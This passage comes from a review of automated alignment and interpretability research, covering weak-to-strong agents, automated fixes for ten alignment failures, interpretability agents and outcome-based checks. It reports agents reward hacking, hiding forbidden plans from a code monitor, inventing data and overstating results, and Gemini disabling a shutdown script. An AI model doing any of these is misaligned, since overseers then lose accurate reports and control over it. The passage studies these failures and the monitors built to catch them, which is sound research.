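Most of the agents' ideas were simple, but Wen and colleagues call a few of them alien. One of these scored 0.75 by throwing away half of the teacher's labels and keeping mainly those that fitted how the strong model already grouped the examples.

Without the vague starting points, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches and made much less progress, although *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that their PGR was still almost three times the human baseline. When the researchers gave more detailed guidance by prescribing a fixed sequence of planning, coding and training, the agents did worse than with no sequence. Without a prescribed sequence, an agent would often test the premise of an idea with a small experiment before starting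 a full training run.

### How far the 0.97 carried

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore reflect a good fit to those particular examples, and new data would be a better test.

The researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on two new tasks, which were to judge whether solutions to mathematical problems and to programming problems were correct. They retuned the settings but did not allow changes to the methods. The best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses from before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

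The last check was a trial at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which is within the noise. According to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, the trial used a method that had scored 0.78, not the one that scored 0.97. But Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's gains had vanished in production.

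The 0.78 method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and corrects the labels accordingly. It needs the strong model to have fairly clear preferences of its own before training, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they failed to draw the preferences out, since they tried only one simple way of asking. One failed attempt with one method is only weak evidence that agents' methods cannot transfer, but it is better evidence that a high PGR on small models does not show that a method will transfer, so transfer has to be tested separately.

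### Hacks that nobody foresaw

Wen and colleagues also describe four kinds of reward hacking, in which agents raised the score without solving the problem. Some agents exploited regularities in the data that happened to predict the right label. Some trained the same method many times with different random numbers, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server, or ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

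The researchers had put considerable work into preventing hacks. On the coding task, for instance, they had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not reveal the answer. None of them predicted the hacks that the agents found, and when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

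A standard precaution also failed on mathematics and code. Each task had a second set of test data, from a different source or of a different difficulty, which should expose a method that has only learned the quirks of its training data. Methods that exploited such quirks passed this test too, because the quirks were present in both sets. The researchers therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, as they did with their own two.

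This experience is why they think the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations. How much alignment research agents could take over in this way depends on how many problems have a usable score. Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that many do. PGR works for several problems about supervising stronger models, and automated audits can measure the alignment of models in production. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise against it, and refining it until it is hard enough to hack that the agents produce something interesting. Under that plan, agents would come up with the ideas and run the experiments, while people would fix the rubric.

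### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to faults that developers already worry about. They chose ten, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, and for each picked a small open-weight model that showed the fault clearly. The version they later posted on arXiv has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and some softer wording. In the original, they wrote that the work was comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to benchmarks that people specified in advance, which is more accurate because fallible humans chose them.

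A run began with four agents searching the literature and writing up earlier methods as short recipes. Five agents on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the recipes and the leaderboard, chose a method, wrote the code and submitted it for approval. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents.

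For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect, so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. This meant an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting another. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline, its total is zero.

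A model can also become safer by becoming useless, so a capability filter rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following. It compared 95% confidence intervals and rejected a method only if the trained model's interval lay wholly below the original model's. With a few hundred questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points for the filter to detect it. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but every one of these methods passed the filter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. The later version's phrase, "largely preserving", fits these figures better than the original "preserving".

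Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. It tested the same underlying fault in a different setting. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the held-out benchmark had the model use software tools. The held-out data were stored under a separate operating-system account that the agents had no permission to read.

### Mini-papers and a code monitor

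Nobody could rerun 1,601 methods by hand, so the researchers made the agents write a mini-paper on each one before training. It had to explain why the fault arises and why the method should help, cite at least five earlier works, and set out the training objective, data and settings. The system froze the text before any result came in, so an agent could not make up a reason for a score after seeing it. Registering a medical trial in advance gives the same protection.

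A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and approved a method only if the training data did not come from the agent or another stronger model and the method used no benchmark data. A second monitor compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed in substance, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. Any edit to the code required a new approval, and the scoring program rejected unapproved code.

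These arrangements establish what an agent did, but finding out why its method works is harder. On sycophancy, the unrestricted agents closed 26.4% of the gap. To find out why, the researchers ran a side experiment that repeated the search three times with restrictions, with at least 150 methods in each run. Explaining this one result therefore took about three times as much searching as finding it. Agents who could only train the model to imitate example answers closed 4.5% of the gap when they could make up their own data and 6.0% with public data. When the agents could also add a term that pulls the model's answers towards those of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. The training objective therefore seems to matter more than the data, at least for this fault in this model, though each condition was run only once.

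### Results and transfer

The agents found methods that improved the scores on all ten failures, though by very different amounts. Researchers proposed their own ideas for seven, and the last column shows how long the agents took to beat the researchers' best idea for each.

| Failure | Share of gap closed by the best method | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0.0 |
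| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | no human ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 7.4 |

The models and benchmarks differ from row to row, so the rows do not rank the faults by how hard they are to fix.

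On every failure, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For two further tests, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the best held-out score for each failure. These methods kept their gains when used to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the untrained model on almost every comparison in Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios meant to draw out bad behaviour, and another scores the worst thing the target did from 1 to 10. Petri is the cleanest of the tests because nobody had used it to choose between these methods.

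These checks are stronger than the April study's, and the gains held up under all of them. The weak point is that Claude models filled every role. One proposed the methods and approved the code, while another ran the audits and judged them. If these models share a blind spot, for example about what counts as deception, a method that exploits it could pass every check.

Side experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* show that whether the same agents, with the same computing budget, produce a general fix can depend on which benchmarks researchers ask them to improve. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others the team had not seen. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods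 brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they had not seen.

The researchers also had to anticipate what the agents would sacrifice. In two week-long runs on larger models, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, on a scale where 100 means every gap is fully closed. It did so partly by making the model refuse harmless requests, and a filter the researchers had installed to catch this rejected it. The best attempt that passed every filter reached 21.6. Of the 73 attempts the filters rejected, 69 had produced models that refused too much. Without the refusal filter, the researchers would have reported more than twice the improvement, part of it gained by making the model less helpful.

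### Cheating, and luck without cheating

After each run, another monitor read the full record of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a second reading confirmed or dismissed each suspicion. These checks found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it had built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves code. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and the researchers reported none of them as a best method.

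The true number could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not reveal them.

A search can also produce a lucky score when nobody cheats. The researchers call it cheating if an agent submits one method twice and keeps the higher score, but luck can raise the score in much the same way when five agents submit 150 slightly different methods and the researchers keep the highest score.

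To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that 150 methods are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed random errors. About one such error in 150 lies more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the largest of 150 will usually be near that level. Its expected value is roughly 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

The benchmarks had around 200 test examples on average. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the untrained model also got half right, the gap to a perfect score is 50 points, so one standard error is 7% of the gap. Averaging three benchmarks reduces the standard error to about 4% of the gap, and the best of 150 equal methods would then appear to close roughly 10% of the gap by luck. This rough estimate is probably too high, because every method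 answered the same questions and their errors would partly coincide.

Luck on that scale cannot explain most of the differences in the table. For jailbreaks, the best method closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%. For sycophancy, the figures are 26% and 12%, and luck could account for a good part of that difference.

An audit of methods from different parts of the leaderboard supports the same conclusion. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Nearly all of the improvement that the audit could detect came between the untrained model and the middle method. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of the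 two failures, and they leave the explanation open. The benchmarks may stop being useful guides past a certain point, the small models may already have been about as safe as they could get, or further gains may come slowly. In any of these cases, a group that runs such a search has little reason to prefer the top method to a simpler one that scores somewhat lower until a fresh test shows a difference between them.

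### Were ideas the scarce part?

The August study can also help show whether alignment researchers were short of ideas. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. Chen's team then implemented the ideas faithfully and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass that idea.

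The comparison favours the agents in one important way, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results. A person whose idea raised two benchmarks but slightly lowered a third scored zero and could not revise it, whereas an agent could look at the separate benchmark scores, find the one that had fallen and try again. All the human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, which is why the table shows the agents ahead on reward hacking from the start. On social bias, the agents needed 6.7 hours to find a valid method that scored above zero.

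On jailbreaks, five agents needed 14.5 hours of trying, scoring and revising to outscore a human idea that its author had never been able to test. On the four failures where a human idea passed the capability filter and scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours. If the agents had simply had better ideas, they would have been ahead from the first few attempts, so their advantage seems to have come mostly from feedback. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had stronger ideas.

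A second test avoids this problem by giving both sides the chance to revise. The researchers started 30 new runs, each from a different one of the 30 human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave each of five agents a different human idea. These agents explored more widely at first, but within about 20 methods they had settled into the same few approaches as the other agents.

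Every run still drew on human ideas, because all the agents read the published literature first. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on a single published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both built on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The experiment shows that one more idea from an experienced researcher adds little once agents have read the existing papers and can test variations easily. Ideas were not scarce for well-studied faults like these, but they may be for a problem with no literature to draw on.

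The April agents, by contrast, did much better when people gave them different directions to explore. Hints about where to look may have helped them more because they had no shared survey of earlier methods, only four baselines and some common tools.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

All of these agents were far more capable than the models they trained. If developers want to rely on automated alignment research, a model will eventually have to help align its successor. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The difference in ability was small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

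Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together, as measured by Petri. It could write training data but could not change the training method. Filters rejected attempts that made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to recognise that it was being tested. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

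Coming so close with so little data is striking, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts to raise that score, whereas Anthropic's own training also had to cover many things the experiment did not measure, such as political bias. Reaching 65% against 72% therefore does not mean being nine tenths of the way to an aligned model. The result is even further from what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate from all the evidence of how likely a model is to be scheming against its developers.

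### What the agents sped up and what people supplied

In both studies, the agents generated hypotheses faster than people could have, mostly by recombining and adjusting methods that people had published. People still chose the problems. They decided, without a score to guide them, that weak-to-strong supervision was a good model of supervising superhuman systems and that these ten faults were worth fixing.

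The experiments sped up most. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid their human participants $150 an hour, and five agents could work through two nights without a break. The speedup depended on training runs that took only half an hour. If a fault showed up only after an agent had worked for days, there would be time for far fewer attempts.

A program did the routine verification. It scored each of the 1,601 methods, compared the method's code with its description and tested it for lost capability. People had to examine only the ten winners, and the mini-papers made that manageable. This reduction in human review is the main attraction of a fixed score for a group that is short of reviewers.

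The other part took place before the agents started. For every benchmark they considered, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. They checked that the labels were correct, that the benchmark differed from the others in the set, and that it drew out the behaviour in question rather than just confusion about the instructions. They also had to come up with the held-out tests and the filter for needless refusals that later rejected the highest score. An agent can be given that work too, but no score would measure how well it had done it. And if nobody has written a benchmark for a fault, the agents have nothing to work on.

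A group that wants to copy these experiments should therefore expect its experts to spend their time building the set of tests and trying the highest-scoring methods in new settings. It can leave most of the ideas and nearly all of the training runs to agents, provided that a high score requires doing well on several different benchmarks.

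## Interpretability: proposing, testing and confirming explanations

Agents that search for training methods have a score to improve from the start. Interpretability researchers more often begin with a question, such as what one small part of a network does, and no benchmark contains the answer. They produce an explanation in words, and several explanations can fit the same measurements.

### One attention head, step by step

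GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit, a set of the model's components that together perform a task. This circuit is made up of attention heads. At each word, an attention head gives a weight to that word and to every earlier one, and passes on information mainly from the words with the largest weights. Wang's group called one of the model's 144 heads, head 9.9, a "name mover", claiming that it copies the correct name from earlier in the sentence to the end, where the model predicts the next word.

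Researchers often form a hypothesis about what an attention head does by looking at its attention weights. If head 9.9 attends mostly to "Mary" when the model reaches the final "to", they might guess that the head copies her name. They need to test this guess because a head can attend to a word without affecting the prediction.

The usual test is activation patching, which replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different input. A researcher runs the model on the original sentence, then on a second one that differs in one respect: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". The researcher saves the output of head 9.9 at the last word of the second sentence, runs the first sentence again, and inserts the saved output in place of the head's new output. Nothing else has changed, so any difference in the prediction must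 come from head 9.9.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores "Mary" 3 points above "John" on the first sentence and 3 points below on the second. If the patch cuts Mary's lead from 3 to 1.8, this head accounts for 1.2 points, or 20%, of the 6-point difference between the two sentences.

That would show that the head matters, but not yet that it copies the answer. It would rule out that the head copies whichever name comes first, because Mary comes first in both sentences and the patch would then have no effect. But the head might instead mark John as the wrong answer, and the patch would still reduce Mary's lead because the head would stop marking John. A third sentence can test this: "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary", so if the head copies the answer, patching in its output from this sentence should make almost no difference.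 If the head marks the wrong name, the patched output marks Tom instead of John, and Mary's lead over John should shrink.

The researcher then repeats the tests with other names, verbs and sentence structures, because a head that copies names in sentences about shops may do something else in other sentences. Each test takes seconds on a model this small. Thinking of rival explanations takes longer, and a researcher who never considers that the head might mark the wrong name has no reason to write the sentence about Tom.

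An explanation is more convincing if someone can use it to change what the model does. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They considered several explanations, including that the model now treated the wrong answers as true. They concluded that internal signals of harm interact with a refusal signal, and that this reduces certain heads' attention to the correct answer. Turning down the refusal signal alone brought accuracy back to 93%. The refusal signal clearly matters, but turning it down could help by some route other than attention. Measuring whether attention to the correct answer also recovers would test that.

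### An agent that seemed to match the experts

Every component in a circuit needs this treatment, so researchers would like agents to do the work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its conclusions with those of six published circuit analyses, including the one for Mary and John.

The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, so it did not have to find the circuit itself. For each component, it repeatedly read the results so far, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, until it settled on an explanation. Its tools included activation patching, attention weights and the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate state into predictions of the next word. It could also write its own prompts, such as "The company and the client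 discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to", which it used to test whether a head's behaviour depended on grammatical roles or on the presence of people. The researchers ran the agent three times on every component, and it made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis. Claude then sorted the components into groups with a shared function.

A second model, GPT-5, graded the agent's explanations by matching each to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the description of the right group. On this measure the agent looked competitive with the experts, though it usually fell short of a perfect match.

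A much simpler baseline did about as well. Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools, including patching with ten randomly chosen sentences, and explained each component in one pass. It could not run follow-up experiments.

So either the agent's experiments added almost nothing, or the marking failed to show what they added. Haklay and colleagues lean towards the marking as the explanation, because the agent did test its ideas on new kinds of sentence, and comparing only final answers ignores those tests. The marking is certainly lenient. GPT-5 had to choose one of the experts' descriptions, and the smallest set, for a circuit that compares numbers, contains only two, so a random choice would be right half the time.

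Some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. An earlier study of the Mary and John task in another model, Pythia-160M, had labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still describe what the head does on the original task, since the passages covered a broader range of text. But under the study's marking, an agent that correctly noticed the exceptions would lose points.

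### Remembering the answer

Claude had also seen at least one of the answers before. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the Mary and John circuit without running any experiments, it listed individual heads and their roles, including head 9.9 as a name mover. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

This was not obvious from the agent's ordinary work. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and it still made mistakes. For another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude did not appear to remember the paper but could guess an algorithm much like the published one. A high score could therefore come from experiments, memory or a good guess.

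To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers spoiled them by degrees. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent saw the real result, and at α = 1 it saw only noise. Both the agent and the one-pass system got much worse once α passed 0.7, so both were using the experimental results. Noise would have made little difference if Claude had been reciting from memory. At lower values of α, their performance dropped very little, either because Claude fell back on memory or because it could still make out the real pattern.

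Some arithmetic makes the second possibility quite plausible. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and four other words 0.05 each, and the shuffle is different for every prompt. At α = 0.7, "Mary" still averages 0.38 over many prompts, against 0.155 for each other word. At α = 0.9 the averages are 0.26 and 0.185, a difference an agent could easily miss with only ten prompts. An agent with no memory of the circuit could therefore show much the same pattern of results. The test rules out pure recitation, but measuring what an agent can discover still requires circuits the agent has never read about.

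### A check that needs no expert answers

Haklay and colleagues propose a check based on the network's behaviour. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. A head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately, measured how far the model's predictions moved on 40 examples, and averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

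A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

(*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

and the score for the grouping is the average over all heads. A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.33. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that heads are typically closer to another group than to their own.

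The table gives the scores for the five circuits in this test. The last two columns are averages over repeated runs.

| Task and model | Heads | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | 18 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | 14 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | 8 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
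| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | 27 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | 64 | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent again did about as well as the one-pass system, and both beat random groups. But the experts scored well above both systems on three of the circuits, most clearly on the largest, where both systems scored below zero. The agent looked competitive when GPT-5 compared descriptions, but it looks much weaker here. The experts' groupings are also fairly loose, since none scores above 0.21.

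In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores also agreed better with the experts' groupings, which Haklay and colleagues take as a sign that the check works. This support is only partial, because they had found reasons to doubt those same expert labels. There was almost no relationship in the fifth circuit, from Pythia-160M, the model with the disputed previous-token head, so either the labels or the check could be wrong. The check also tests only the grouping, so it could confirm that head 9.9 does the same job as head 10.0, another name mover, without showing what that job is.

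### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of memory by leaving out the Mary and John task, which models may remember, and using 84 small networks whose workings were already known. Each network began as a short program that a compiler turned into a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each component's job the same.

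One of these networks calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the sequence x, a, x, x, it should produce 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Its first component marks each letter as an "x" or not, and its second averages the marks. An agent that explains the network correctly should identify what each component does.

The researchers' agent examined each component, proposed a role for it and designed an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refuted that role, the agent tried another. At the end, it chose a label for each component from a list of five, described the component's role in words, and worked out what the whole network does. Two models marked the descriptions, and the lower mark counted. People who marked a sample of the descriptions mostly agreed with the models.

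| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task identified correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents' scores on the labels overstate their ability. Of the 163 components, 72 have the same label, so an agent that used it for every component would have been right 44% of the time. The agents also saw examples of each network's inputs and outputs, and could sometimes have worked out the task from those without understanding the circuit. The descriptions are the hardest part to get right by luck, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

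Khan and colleagues also examined where the agents failed. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, because the test plan was incomplete, the code crashed, or the agent never reached a verdict. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half its code failed to run. The researchers conclude that reliable validation is the main obstacle, which is fairly direct evidence that agents doing this kind of work are limited by checking rather than by ideas.

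Part of that obstacle should shrink as models get better at programming, which they have done quickly since June. Incomplete tests are more worrying because an agent gets an error message when its code crashes, but not when it fails to consider a rival explanation.

These circuits are also very small, averaging two components each. In a separate trial on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, the researchers used a published ten-component circuit that adds three numbers. Claude explained eight components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. These results are encouraging, but the answers were already published, so the models could have recalled them.

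### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Besides removing the evidence, as in the noise test, researchers can remove the thing to be explained by running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Thomas Heap and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders applied to trained networks with ones applied to networks with random weights. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A language model usually writes an explanation of each feature from text that activates it, and an automatic score measures how well the explanation predicts where the feature will be active. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks received scores similar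 to those from the trained ones.

This is possible because even a random network processes the same word in a consistent way. If a feature were active whenever the word "river" appeared, an explanation that mentions rivers would predict its activity well. But the explanation would describe a pattern in the text, and would be just as accurate if the network had never learned anything. A high score is therefore no evidence that researchers have found something the network learned.

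The obvious control is to run the whole procedure with the same settings on both the trained network and a copy with random weights. If the explanations score 0.75 on the first and 0.70 on the second, only the difference of 0.05 can count as evidence about what training produced. This takes machine time but hardly any expert time, so agents could do it routinely.

Circuits need a slightly different control, because a random copy of GPT-2 Small cannot complete the sentence about Mary and so has no ability for the agent to explain. A researcher can instead include heads from the trained model that have no effect on the task, without telling the agent which they are. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent only components that belonged to the circuit, so it never had to conclude that a head played no part. An agent that gives every head an interesting role would therefore do well in their study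 but badly with this control.

### Agents in daily use at Goodfire

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used agents on less tidy problems. *You and Your Research Agent*, its 2025 account of several months of this work, describes an early trial with Evo 2, a model of DNA. The company gave its agent a sparse autoencoder and the *E. coli* genome, and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found one that is active on the genes for ribosomal RNA, which helps cells make proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in their paper on Evo 2.

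Checking is easier in biology because scientists already know where those genes are and can compare their positions with the feature's activity. Nobody has a similar map for honesty in a language model.

The company also describes three recurring faults that made results look better than they were. Agents took shortcuts, such as inventing data when they could not download the real dataset and drawing the trend they expected. They put a positive spin on poor results, in one case calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". (F1 measures how well a classifier finds the right cases without false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) They also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, accepting results such as 100% accuracy that would have made an experienced researcher suspicious.

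Goodfire expects many of these faults to fade as models improve, and uses critic agents to catch some of them, but it still names human verification as the main bottleneck to running more experiments. An agent writing software can revise its code until the tests pass, but a research agent has to judge whether an experiment is finished and whether a null result is real. The company says researchers learn to make these judgments from experience and find it hard to put what they know into words.

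This backlog of unread results is less harmful than a backlog of unread code. Goodfire calls it "shallow validation debt", because researchers can leave a result unread and continue related work, while code that nobody understands makes every later change harder. This is true only if nobody builds on the unread results. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiments shared their findings on a forum and used them to choose what to try next. If interpretability agents did the same, a bug that one agent mistook for a breakthrough could influence the work of all the others before a person had looked at it.

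### Validation on a measurable task

Some researchers have responded by expecting less from explanations and giving more weight to results. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained in December 2025 why their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. One difficulty is that when researchers patch one component, others sometimes compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret.

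The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and looks for a proxy task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. They choose a task only if succeeding at it would make them believe they had come closer to the goal.

They learned this from their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a network's activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough or what the improvement allowed them to do. They learned more when they tried the autoencoders on actual tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

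Their main example of the new approach is work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The model showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. The team computed a steering vector, a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

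This result still needs checking. Google DeepMind's team points out that the main difficulty with such work is showing that the behaviour depends on recognising the test and is not a side effect of the intervention. One way to check would be to steer the model with random vectors of the same size.

An explanation of a model's behavior is also testable if it makes a prediction that could fail. Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving math problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. If so, a clearer instruction should fix the behavior, and when the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This result, which didn't require looking inside the network, fits confusion much better than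 a drive to survive, though it covers only this one setting.

Outcome tests also allow a fair comparison with simpler methods. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons could detect harmful text without extra training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore probably the better choice for someone who has labels and needs only a detector. However, the neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training, where nobody would have known what labels to collect.

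A method can succeed on a proxy task and still fail at the goal, as happened in the training experiments. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits that it should lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically concentrated on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more.

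Another reason is the growing number of incidents, including attacks by AI models on real computer systems. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They can rerun the model in similar conditions, but they can't check their conclusions about its motives against a known answer. If a tool has recovered hidden goals that researchers planted in a test model, it has at least some record of being right, which seems the best available reason to trust it in an investigation.

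### The case for understanding the whole mechanism

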